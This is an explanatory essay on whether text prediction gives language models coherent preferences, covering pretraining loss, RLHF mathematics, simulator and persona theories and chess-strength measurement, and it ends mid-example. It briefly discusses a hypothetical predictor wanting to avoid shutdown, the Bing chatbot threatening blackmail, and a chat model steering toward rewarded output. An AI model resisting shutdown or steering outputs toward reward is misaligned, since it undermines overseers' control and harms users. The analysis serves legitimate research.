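# Whether predicting human text gives a language model coherent preferences, and what RLHF does to its chess

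## What is being asked: prediction, preference and chess strength

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train the network to predict human-written text. Most then tune it further so that its answers suit human raters. Since about 2022, researchers have argued over whether prediction alone can give a network coherent preferences, and whether tuning for the raters damages skills that the raters never score. Chess is useful for studying these questions because players and programmers worked out how to measure chess strength long before language models existed.

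In a half-finished game between two club players, the player to move can win with a quiet knight retreat, but most people at that level would capture a loose pawn and lose the advantage. A program given this game could output the pawn capture as a prediction of the player's move, or the retreat as the best move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, separated these two tasks. Ordinary chess engines look for the best move, while Maia, a program they trained on games between people, predicts the move a human will play.

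Weakening a chess engine does not make it better at predicting the moves of weak players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish, the leading engine, to 15 different search depths and checked how often each version matched the moves of people at various ratings. The stronger versions matched best at almost every level, weak players included. Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on one band of ratings, and each predicted moves best near its own band.

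Like Maia, a language model is trained, at least at first, to predict what people do. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which plays at roughly the level of a skilled human, the record of a game under the names of Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. White had opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which the king moves out on the second move. The model moved Black's king out too, one of the worst replies available, where a sensible opponent would have developed a piece. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious and that their opponents tend to join in. One game and a guess are weak evidence, but the move is what one would expect from a program that continues game records.

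The first question is whether a language model trained to predict human text develops consistent preferences of its own, or only reproduces those of whoever it is writing as. The second is whether RLHF makes the model worse at chess and, if so, whether the model has lost the skill or still has it but no longer shows it.

### What pretraining optimises

A language model works on tokens, which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, describes as chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the network passes over trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages, and at each point it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program compares this output with the token that really came next and computes a loss:

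loss = −log P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the full objective as the sum of this quantity along a text, averaged over the training data. A token adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it probability 1, and its contribution grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Training lowers the average through many small adjustments to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

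In the club game, suppose for simplicity that a move is one token, and that 70% of the players who reached such a position in the training data took the pawn and 30% retreated the knight. One network gives the capture a probability of 0.7 and the retreat 0.3. Using natural logarithms, its loss is 0.36 when the text continues with the capture and 1.20 when it continues with the retreat, for an average of 0.61. Another network gives the winning retreat 0.95 and the capture 0.05. It would win more games, but its average loss is 2.11. The loss formula doesn't include who wins the game, so training pushes toward the 70/30 split, which has the lowest possible average loss.

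Training on prediction can still produce strong chess. In grandmasters' games the good move is usually also the likely one, so a network that predicts those games accurately needs a way to find good moves. It also needs a way to estimate who is playing. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) makes that estimate explicitly. It uses a separate language model for each skill group, adds up the surprisal (negative log probability) of a game's moves under each model, and assigns the player to the group whose model has the lowest total.

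A single network can form a similar estimate internally. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studies a network trained to predict the next character of game records. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, sorted players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 much better than a probe on a randomly initialised network did. Telling a 1700 player from a 1900 player is far harder, but the result fits the idea that a predictor of chess text models the player as well as the board.

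The network outputs a list of probabilities, and software then chooses a move from it. With the same network, software that always takes the most probable move would capture the pawn every time in the example above, while software that samples in proportion to the probabilities would play the retreat in three games out of ten.

### From base model to chat model

A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline about internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been tuned further, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

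Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant in steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the next-token loss but train only on questions or instructions followed by good answers. Next, they collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, and use them to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned network that outputs a single number for the quality of an answer. The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty discourages the model's probabilities from moving far from their values at the start of this step. Training on human comparisons in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many developers now add more reinforcement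 learning with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer.

The result is a chat model, which replies as an assistant in alternating turns. A completion model is any model that people use by giving it text to continue, even if someone has tuned it since pretraining. For example, the Bongcloud model's developer had trained it to follow instructions, but Carlini used it as a completion model by giving it an unfinished game record.

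Lambert points out that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning score each token, whereas RLHF scores a whole response and supplies examples of what to avoid as well as what to produce. RLHF trains chess directly only if someone includes chess in the prompts. If raters are comparing sympathetic and brusque replies to a nervous public speaker, any change in the model's endgame play is a side effect.

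How much we should expect tuning to harm a model's chess depends partly on what tuning does in general. On one view, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory, tuning mainly draws out abilities that the base model already has. Elicitation here means finding the prompt, format or light tuning that makes a model show a skill. If tuning only changes which abilities show, a chat model that plays chess poorly may still have the skill, and a better prompt might bring it out. Lambert thinks the theory fits light tuning better than the compute-heavy training of current frontier models, so we cannot answer the chess question from the theory alone.

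### When preferences are coherent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent prefers X to Y. An agent's comparisons form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, the agent also considers A at least as good as C.

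A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A has cyclic preferences, which cannot be ranked. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, but she prefers C to A. Assigning each stamp a numerical utility fails too, since it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. The cycle may also cost her money. If she will pay ten cents for each swap she likes, a dealer can lead her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and she ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. It depends on disputable assumptions, chiefly that she goes on paying whatever has happened so far.

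A utility function assigns each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, states that for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences form a complete ranking. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 is equivalent to 100, 2, 1. Giving meaning to the distances between them requires choices between gambles. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C.

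To be coherent, a language model's preferences must also be stable across wordings. The logic of preference treats the options as fixed objects, but a model receives text, and the same two options can appear in either order, under different labels or in a paraphrase. If a model picks whichever option is listed first, it has shown no preference between the two. Coherent preferences are choices that stay the same across wordings and contexts and contain no cycles, so that one ranking or utility function describes them.

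Researchers often test for coherent preferences by making the model choose between two options, over many pairs. Because the model must answer every time, the test can't show whether its preferences are complete. The informative failures are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and choices that change when the question is reworded. A few such failures don't prove that a model lacks coherent preferences, since people have them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last or the last to the first.

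Passing the test also doesn't prove that a system cares about what it ranks. A program that always plays the legal move that comes first alphabetically has a complete, transitive and stable ranking of moves, but nobody would say it cares which move it plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the utility function a theorem derives from a person's choices need not match what the person actually desires, though when the function fits the choices well, real desires may still be the best explanation. How far this reasoning applies to a language model depends on what else could explain the fit, and the most obvious alternative is that the model is imitating someone who has the preferences.

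### Authors, characters and the network

A preference expressed in text might belong to at least three things, namely real people, a character in the text, or the network that predicts the text. In the Bongcloud game, the real people are Magnus Carlsen and the thousands of others whose games went into the training data, all of whom have aims. The character is the Black player, who is called Carlsen and is apparently joking. The network computes what that character does next.

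In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate the difference with a story that a base model completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. One can sensibly discuss what David wants, but they consider it riskier to attribute wants to the network that wrote him. They treat a chat model's "Assistant" as another such character, which pretraining makes possible and later tuning selects and refines.

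*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes more firmly between the system and the characters it plays. It uses "simulator" for the network together with the software that samples from it, and "simulacrum" for a character. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and preferences to the extent that it convincingly plays someone who has them, but the paper considers it a mistake to ascribe them to the dialogue system itself. It acknowledges that the distinction starts to look moot once the system playing the role can send e-mails.

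Marks and colleagues are less sure that the network has no purposes of its own behind the characters. They describe two extremes. In one, the network has its own purposes and play-acts the Assistant to serve them. In the other, it has no purposes and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post about the same work, leaves open whether tuning adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

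In a forced-choice test, a chat model's answers are primarily those of the Assistant character, so a consistent ranking in them is evidence about that character. A ranking that stayed the same when the experimenter changed the character would be better evidence about the network.

### How to measure the chess

Experimenters usually give a language model a chess game in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text record with a header (players, result, ratings) followed by numbered moves, such as "1. e4 e5". The model never receives a picture of the board. To continue the record with a legal move, it has to keep track of where every piece stands, whether a king is in check, and whether an earlier king move has ruled out castling.

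Illegal moves are therefore a separate measure, though some have mundane causes. In Carlini's closest call, a colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O, and the prompt had no space after the move. The model continued with "-O", changing the colleague's move to queenside castling (O-O-O), which was also legal, instead of answering it. Experimenters also have to decide how to penalize an illegal move, since the same network can get very different results if it loses the game immediately than if it gets a second try.

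For playing strength the standard measure is the Elo rating. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings, and the Irish Chess Union gives the usual formula in its *Basic Rating Formulae*. Written out for player A against player B, it is:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected score is about 0.76 per game. Over 100 games, that player might win 60, draw 32 and lose 8. After an event, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

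*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) puts the normal range of chess ratings at about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. Lichess, the free site that supplies the games for much of this research, uses a descendant of Elo's system, and its mean rating was 1525 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote. If a model loses every game to its test opponent, the results show that it is much weaker, but not by how much. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, treat the rating difference as indeterminate in such cases and enter a notional 800 points.

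Stockfish is a chess engine that searches ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Experimenters limit its search or its skill setting when they want a beatable opponent and run it at full strength when they want to grade moves. They grade a move by its regret, which is the engine's evaluation after the best move minus its evaluation after the move played, both from the mover's side. If the best move leaves a player 150 centipawns ahead and the chosen one leaves her 50 behind, the regret is 200.

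*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss from a move in estimated winning probability as well as in centipawns, because losing 200 centipawns can decide an even game but hardly matters to a player who is a queen up. It counts a move as a blunder if it lowers that probability by more than 10 percentage points. The paper studies Maia-2, a successor to Maia introduced in *Maia-2* (2024). Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input and predicts the human move. Jiao and colleagues collected over a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. On these positions, with the same weights throughout, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at settings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at 1800 to 1999.

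They then looked for the missing knowledge in the network's internal state. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as king safety and control of particular squares, were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which chooses a move from that internal state, the network at the lowest setting found the best move in 82.8% of positions not used in training. Most of the gain at low settings remained even when they trained that layer only on internal states from the highest setting, so the character's weak play had hidden a good deal of what the network could use.

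The positions were a favourable sample, since the network already solved all of them at a high enough rating setting, and the retrained layer had learned from correct answers. Maia-2 is also a specialised chess network with a dedicated input for ratings. A general language model's closest equivalent is the text it is given, such as the names and ratings in a PGN header, the quality of the moves so far, or a conversation in which it continues the part of a helpful assistant.

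## 2022–2023: arguments over whether a text predictor has aims of its own

During the 2010s, people who wrote about the risks of advanced AI usually pictured one of three designs. An agent pursues a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further instructions. A genie carries out one order and waits for the next. An oracle only answers questions. *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that researchers spent years arguing over which would be safest. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, a writer known as janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that language models such as OpenAI's GPT series are none of the three. On this view, a network trained to predict text has no aims, although it can produce characters that do.

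### The network and its characters

janus compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything that happens when a student sits an algebra exam, but if the student fails, nobody concludes that physics is bad at algebra. The same laws govern the student at the next desk, who passes. Likewise, the same network can continue a text about a saint or a text about a swindler, and the aims belong to the saint and the swindler.

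A good predictor of text can produce characters with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis, after an older claim in AI safety that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. For example, a network that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves should also be able to predict the moves of a beginner or of someone trying to lose.

The essay gives several reasons why a single utility function describes such a network badly. Human writers have incompatible aims, so the network has to predict pamphlets both for and against a new tax. Writers also make mistakes in pursuing their aims, and the network has to predict those too. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, don't serve anyone's goal. When the next token is uncertain, the loss rewards spreading probability over the candidates, whereas an agent that maximises utility has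 no general reason to act more randomly when it is unsure.

A network that writes an ambitious villain will often write his downfall too, because villains in books tend to overreach. If the network shared the villain's aims, it would probably write a story in which he wins.

All this describes what training rewards, and training scores only the network's outputs. A network with some other goal could in principle make the same predictions. janus accepts this and claims only that a network is a simulator to the extent that it really does what the prediction objective rewards.

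janus's "simulator" claim is that when software repeatedly samples a token and adds it to the text, the text develops according to rules the network has learned, much as weather develops according to physical rules. The word can be misread as a stronger claim, that the network contains a small replica of the author and runs it forward to see what comes next. But the network may compute each token in a way that looks nothing like an author at work.

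### Prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since long before language models, argued in April 2023 that a network trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote the text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he points out that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

One of his examples uses hash functions, which turn a piece of text into a short string of characters. Computing the hash of a password is quick, but recovering the password from the hash is practically impossible. Anyone can publish a list that puts each hash before its password. A network reading the list from left to right would have to work out each password from its hash, which the person who made the list never had to do. In a more ordinary case, the researchers behind a scientific paper learned their results by running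 the experiment, while the network has to predict those results from the methods section.

He also uses human mistakes as an example. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors can imitate you, errors included, without being prone to them herself. The chess network Maia-2 behaved somewhat like this. At low rating settings, it blundered while still holding most of what it needed to find the best move.

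Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if networks did it by thinking as humans do. If he is right, we can't learn what a network is like from the characters it plays, any more than we can learn an actress's opinions from her lines. But his argument is about ability and ways of thinking. It gives us a reason not to assume that a network's preferences would be human ones, but no reason to believe that it has any.

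In a comment on the post, Jan Kulveit agreed that nothing about the task stops a predictor at human level, but rejected the rest of the reasoning. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but we learn almost nothing about them from how hard that task is. Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. Kulveit argued that what matters is how a system with limited computing power uses it. Such a system would not try to predict a person's random errors. For systematic errors, the method that takes the least computation might be to reproduce the process that causes them, in which case the network would be thinking like the human.

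Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a trained player that wins a third of its games is doing no better than chance, and has done nothing hard. Networks in 2023 were far from predicting text perfectly, so the difficulty of perfect prediction was little evidence of how they worked.

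### Thinking in order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano's main reply, posted under the copy of Yudkowsky's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bears more directly on preferences. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but pointed out that the loss function doesn't determine whether the model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it.

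Christiano suggested comparing two ways of using a model to predict the outcome of a news story. One is to have it predict the outcome directly, and the other is to have it predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from having learned to copy useful steps from people. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. The model has learned a great deal about news stories that people don't know, but he thought imitating human steps was the most useful approach for most valuable work. He expected the balance between the two to remain an empirical question until models became far stronger.

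One could run the same comparison in chess. Given only a game record, the network has to work out a plausible next move internally. If the record includes a commentator's notes, the network can first write "the knight is pinned, so the pawn on d5 is loose" and then predict a move that follows from that sentence, so imitating the commentator's style of reasoning helps it find the move.

Suppose the question is which of two jobs is better. If the model continues someone's deliberation ("the pay is good, but I'd miss the sea"), the weighing happens in the text and changes with the person. If the model instead works out internally which job that person would choose, it needs some representation of their priorities, but those priorities still belong to the person.

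A commenter called titotal imagined a much stronger GPT trained on every human chess game, with all computer games removed. titotal expected it to become brilliant at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves, but thought Stockfish would still beat it easily because Stockfish's developers built it to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training records state the winner before the moves, one can start a new record by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor would then produce superhuman moves for White. titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games.

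The club game from earlier shows how much such a heading can do. There 70% of players took the pawn and 30% played the winning knight retreat. Suppose that the player went on to win half the games after the capture and 90% after the retreat. Bayes' rule gives the share of retreats among the games that the player won:

P(retreat | win) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

The heading raises the chance of the best move from 30% to 44%. This adds up over a long game, but the network still misses the best move more than half the time. A move that nobody in the data would ever play still has a probability of zero, unless the network has learned something about chess that applies beyond the games it was trained on. So Shlomi's superhuman player is possible only if the network generalises well, which he assumes. The aim of winning also came from the person who typed the heading, who could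 have made the same network play for a loss by typing the opposite result.

### Role-play without a settled role

In May 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds took up janus's distinction in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published later that year. They thought the comparison with an actor was slightly misleading, because an actor studies one character in advance and then plays it. A language model begins with many characters who could have produced the text so far, and each new sentence rules some out. They compared this to improvised theatre.

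Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot instead gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object, and when the person gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which it could not do if it had settled on one at the start. They note that this is easily fixed by letting the chatbot write the object down in hidden notes.

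One can test preferences the same way, by asking the model which of two paintings it prefers and generating the answer many times from the same starting point. If the answers split, the model had not settled on one before it began to write. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of a preference, because nearly everyone in the training data might have chosen the same painting.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and that a chatbot is nothing but role-play. The twenty-questions game does not support a claim this strong, because it shows only that the system had not chosen an object. A network could lack a settled object and still have a stable leaning that shows up in whatever character it plays.

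They find the role-play idea most useful for explaining alarming conversations. In February 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to threaten blackmail and to declare its love. On their account, the conversations had drifted toward familiar plots, the rejected lover and the rogue AI, and the model continued those plots rather than revealing what it was really like underneath. Tuning a model toward one friendly character changes which characters are likely, but they concentrate on base models and say little about what else tuning might change.

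### Being trained to predict and being a predictor

Critics often call a language model "just a next-token predictor" to suggest that it can't really think, and so can't really want anything. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) replies that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet someone doing long division is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy.

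According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* had already matched terms used for language models to terms used in this kind of theory, such as "simulator" to "generative model" and low predictive loss to low prediction error. If people learn this way and still have preferences, then learning by prediction can't by itself rule preferences out.

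Alexander supports the point with Anthropic's research on how its language model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curve to compare the count with the maximum line length. This method would be hard to guess from the training objective, even though predicting a line break is a plain case of next-token prediction.

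This rebuts a bad argument against preferences but doesn't show that a language model has them. Hunger and ambition presumably evolved because of what they led people to do, whereas pretraining never scores a prediction by its consequences. In Alexander's analogy, the AI company plays the role of evolution. It can select for consequences, but it does so mostly through later tuning and its choice of which models to release.

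### Would a predictor want predictable text?

janus doubts that a network trained to predict text values accurate prediction, because valuing it would lead to behavior that pretraining does not reward. A network that valued accurate prediction would have a motive to make the world easier to predict. It might write dull, repetitive text or encourage its users to send it simpler prompts. janus adds that it should also want to improve itself and avoid being shut down, since both would help it predict more.

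For example, suppose that at some point in the training data, half of similar texts continue with a stock phrase that is easy to predict, and the other half with ten random letters. Even a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 26 ≈ 3.26 nats on each random letter (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Its total loss is therefore about 32.6 nats on the ten letters and close to zero on the stock phrase.

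An accurate network gives each continuation a probability of ½, for an average loss of 0.69 nats at the fork. If another network gives the stock phrase 0.9 and the letters 0.1 to steer toward the easy text, its average loss there is 1.20 nats. After the fork, both networks are scored on the same text, because people wrote it before training began. Half the time that text is the random letters, and both lose 16.3 nats on average. The attempt at steering therefore adds 0.51 nats of loss at the fork and doesn't reduce the loss afterward.

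The result would be different if the training program let the network write the continuation and then scored its predictions of that text. The steering network would reach the random letters only one time in ten, and its average loss after the fork would fall from 16.3 to about 3.3 nats. Steering lowers the network's loss when its output affects what it will later have to predict, which doesn't happen in ordinary pretraining.

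Pretraining does reward a kind of looking ahead. The network can reuse its calculations at one word when it predicts later words, so training favours storing information that will be useful then, such as the name of a character who will return. This improves the network's later predictions but does not change the text, which is fixed.

The argument shows only that pretraining doesn't reward a network for acting on a preference for predictable text. Such a preference could still arise by accident, and the loss would not remove it if it never made the predictions worse. The argument also stops applying once developers train a model on text it has written itself, as in RLHF, where a reward for the whole answer can reinforce steering early sentences toward a good ending.

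In *artifex0's Shortform*, the forum user artifex0 tried to test chatbots directly for a preference for predictable text. artifex0 asked them to guess whether he or she was thinking of 1 or 0. In both versions of the test, a chatbot guessing 1 was to reply "1". A chatbot guessing 0 was to reply "zero" in one version and a string of random letters in the other. A system that preferred predictable text might avoid guessing 0 when that meant writing random letters.

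GPT-4 split its answers evenly in the first version. In the second, it nearly always answered "1", occasionally answered "0", which the instructions did not allow, and never produced the random letters. Gemini Advanced behaved similarly, though it somewhat favoured one answer even in the first version. Claude 3 gave both answers in the first version and produced a different random string every time in the second.

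The avoidance was probably not luck. artifex0 generated ten answers for each of several wordings, and a fair coin has only about a one in a thousand chance of landing on a given side ten times in a row. But the experiment doesn't show the cause. All three systems were chat models that their developers had tuned on judgements of whole answers. Raters may well dislike gibberish, and people asked the same question might also prefer to type a single digit. If GPT-4's answers were evidence that it likes predictable text, Claude 3's would be equally good evidence that it likes random text. A test of the claim about pretraining would at least have to use base models, vary the two answers so that the random one was not also the strange one, and repeat the question many more times.

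One person who replied to artifex0 said that an older base model, asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme, would usually write one, finish it and move on to something else, such as a blog post. Chat models, the person said, began without rhymes but gradually slid back into them, as if heading for a kind of answer that had earned high rewards. This is one user's impression, but it fits the difference in training. The same person insisted that a base model cares only about predicting the next token. janus would avoid the word "cares", but both accounts suggest that a base model will not steer a poem toward rhyme for the sake of a later reward.

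### Three authors and a cycle

Suppose a network predicts people perfectly and has no aims beyond those of its characters. Its answers to questions about preferences can still be incoherent, even if every person it learned from has coherent preferences. A small example shows this.

Three equally common kinds of author write about three chess openings, A, B and C. The first kind ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In the training text, these authors often answer questions about which of two openings they prefer, and nothing else in the text reveals which kind of author is writing.

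| Question | First author | Second author | Third author | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | B | A | A, probability 2/3 |
| B or C? | B | B | C | B, probability 2/3 |
| C or A? | A | C | C | C, probability 2/3 |

A perfect predictor gives the probabilities in the last column. These favor A over B, B over C and C over A, so its preferences form a cycle. In voting theory, this is Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority's preferences can be cyclic even when no individual voter's are.

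What would it cost the network to be coherent instead? Suppose we require its answers to come from one utility scale, using the standard formula

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(X) − u(Y)))

This is the Elo formula with different units. The problem is like rating three players in a circle who each beat the next one two times out of three. Their records are equal, so they all get the same rating. Equal utilities give a probability of ½ for every pair.

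No other scale gives a lower average loss. Let d be the utility of the opening that wins a pair minus the utility of the one that loses it. The average loss on that pair is ln(1 + e^−d) + d/3. The three values of d around the cycle add up to zero, so the d/3 terms cancel. The remaining sum is smallest when every d is zero, because ln(1 + e^−d) curves upward and any unequal values raise the total.

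With probabilities of ½, the network's loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats per answer. With the correct probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, it is about 0.637. Coherence raises the loss by about 0.057 nats per answer, so training on these texts pushes the network toward the cycle.

The cycle depends on asking each question in a fresh context. Suppose instead that the questions come one after another in the same text, and the network has just written that it prefers A to B. Only the first and third kinds of author would have written that, and they are now equally likely. If the network next chooses B over C, only the first kind remains, and the network will certainly choose A over C. If it chooses C over B, only the third kind remains, and it will choose C over A. Either way, the three answers form a consistent ranking. Each answer narrows down the kind of author the network is imitating, and an experimenter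 who started again might get a different but equally consistent ranking.

Anything else that identifies the author has the same effect. If a signature at the top of the page shows that the first kind of author is writing, a perfect predictor answers A, B and A every time and has zero loss. Knowing the author lowers the loss by 0.637 nats per answer, about eleven times the loss the network adds by being coherent without knowing the author. On these texts, training rewards identifying the author much more than matching the mixture exactly.

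The mixture is also coherent when most authors agree. Suppose 80% of them rank the openings A, B, C and the other two kinds make up 10% each. The network prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9 and A to C with probability 0.8, so its most likely answers follow the majority's ranking. The same happens whenever more than half of the authors share a complete ranking, since that group is a majority on every pair. However, the strengths of these preferences don't fit a single utility scale. On such a scale, the gap between A and C would be the sum of the other two gaps, so the preference for A over C should be the strongest, but here it is the weakest.

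The example proves that accurate prediction does not guarantee coherent preferences and can even work against them, but not that real models have cyclic preferences. People mostly agree on many questions, such as whether it is better to find money or lose it. Real text is also full of clues about its author, so a network seldom has to predict an even mixture. Finally, a network's capacity is limited, and storing one common ranking may take less of it than keeping track of several groups. Training might then favor the common ranking despite the loss of 0.057 nats, because the network can use the saved capacity elsewhere. Researchers began measuring how coherent models' choices are in earnest in 2025.

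A coherent result also would not show that the network has preferences of its own. In the 80% case, a program that only predicts a crowd gives a transitive ranking because the crowd largely shares one. To tell the network's own preferences from predicted ones, an experimenter would have to change the character, or compare the same model before and after tuning, as later experiments did.

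## 2022–2023: what RLHF rewards and how it can lower other skills

A base model's chess comes from the players it learned to predict. RLHF also trains the model to win the approval of raters, who may know little about chess and are usually judging something else. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early version of the procedure. The team started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and used about 40 contractors as raters to produce InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions.

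### From comparisons to a reward

The contractors first wrote good answers for supervised fine-tuning. For the next step, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number r. They assumed that the rewards of two answers determine how often a rater prefers one to the other:

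P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula used earlier as a utility scale for chess openings. When two answers' scores differ by 1, 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one, and when they differ by 2, 88% do.

The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the other answer's, the loss is 0.13, and if it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' written answers had an average reward of 0.

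The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted contractors' choices with 72% accuracy when they had trained on those contractors' comparisons, and with 70% accuracy when they had not. The reward therefore captures something that raters share, though they often disagree.

Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a talk on preference data, objects that one number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. He adds that people's preferences drift, depend on how the question is worded, and can form cycles. If raters' choices among three answers form the same cycle as the three authors' choices did earlier, the best-fitting rewards are equal, so the reward model scores the answers as a tie. Its ranking of the answers to any one prompt therefore never contains a cycle, but it may change when someone rewords the prompt.

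### Reward minus a penalty

In the last step, the language model answers prompts and the training program adjusts its weights to increase this quantity:

objective = average reward − β × KL

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting probability of an answer y, and p(y) its new probability. Then

KL = sum over all answers y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

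This is zero if no probability has changed and positive otherwise. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting point. For InstructGPT, the starting point was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty does not protect a skill that the fine-tuning has already damaged.

The best possible probabilities have a simple form:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective and cancelling p₀ leaves

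objective = β ln Z − β × (the KL of p measured from p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second can only lower the total, and it is zero exactly when p equals p*.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule in *SuperHF*, their attempt to replace the reinforcement learning step with something simpler. The old probability is the prior, and e^(r/β) takes the place of the evidence. Here the evidence is that raters would like the answer, whereas in the earlier example of a game record headed with White's victory, it was that White had won.

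### Three replies to a chess move

Suppose that before RLHF, a chess model has a 0.60 probability of answering a user's move with a strong move, 0.30 with a weak move, and 0.10 with friendly commentary that contains no move. Let β = 1.

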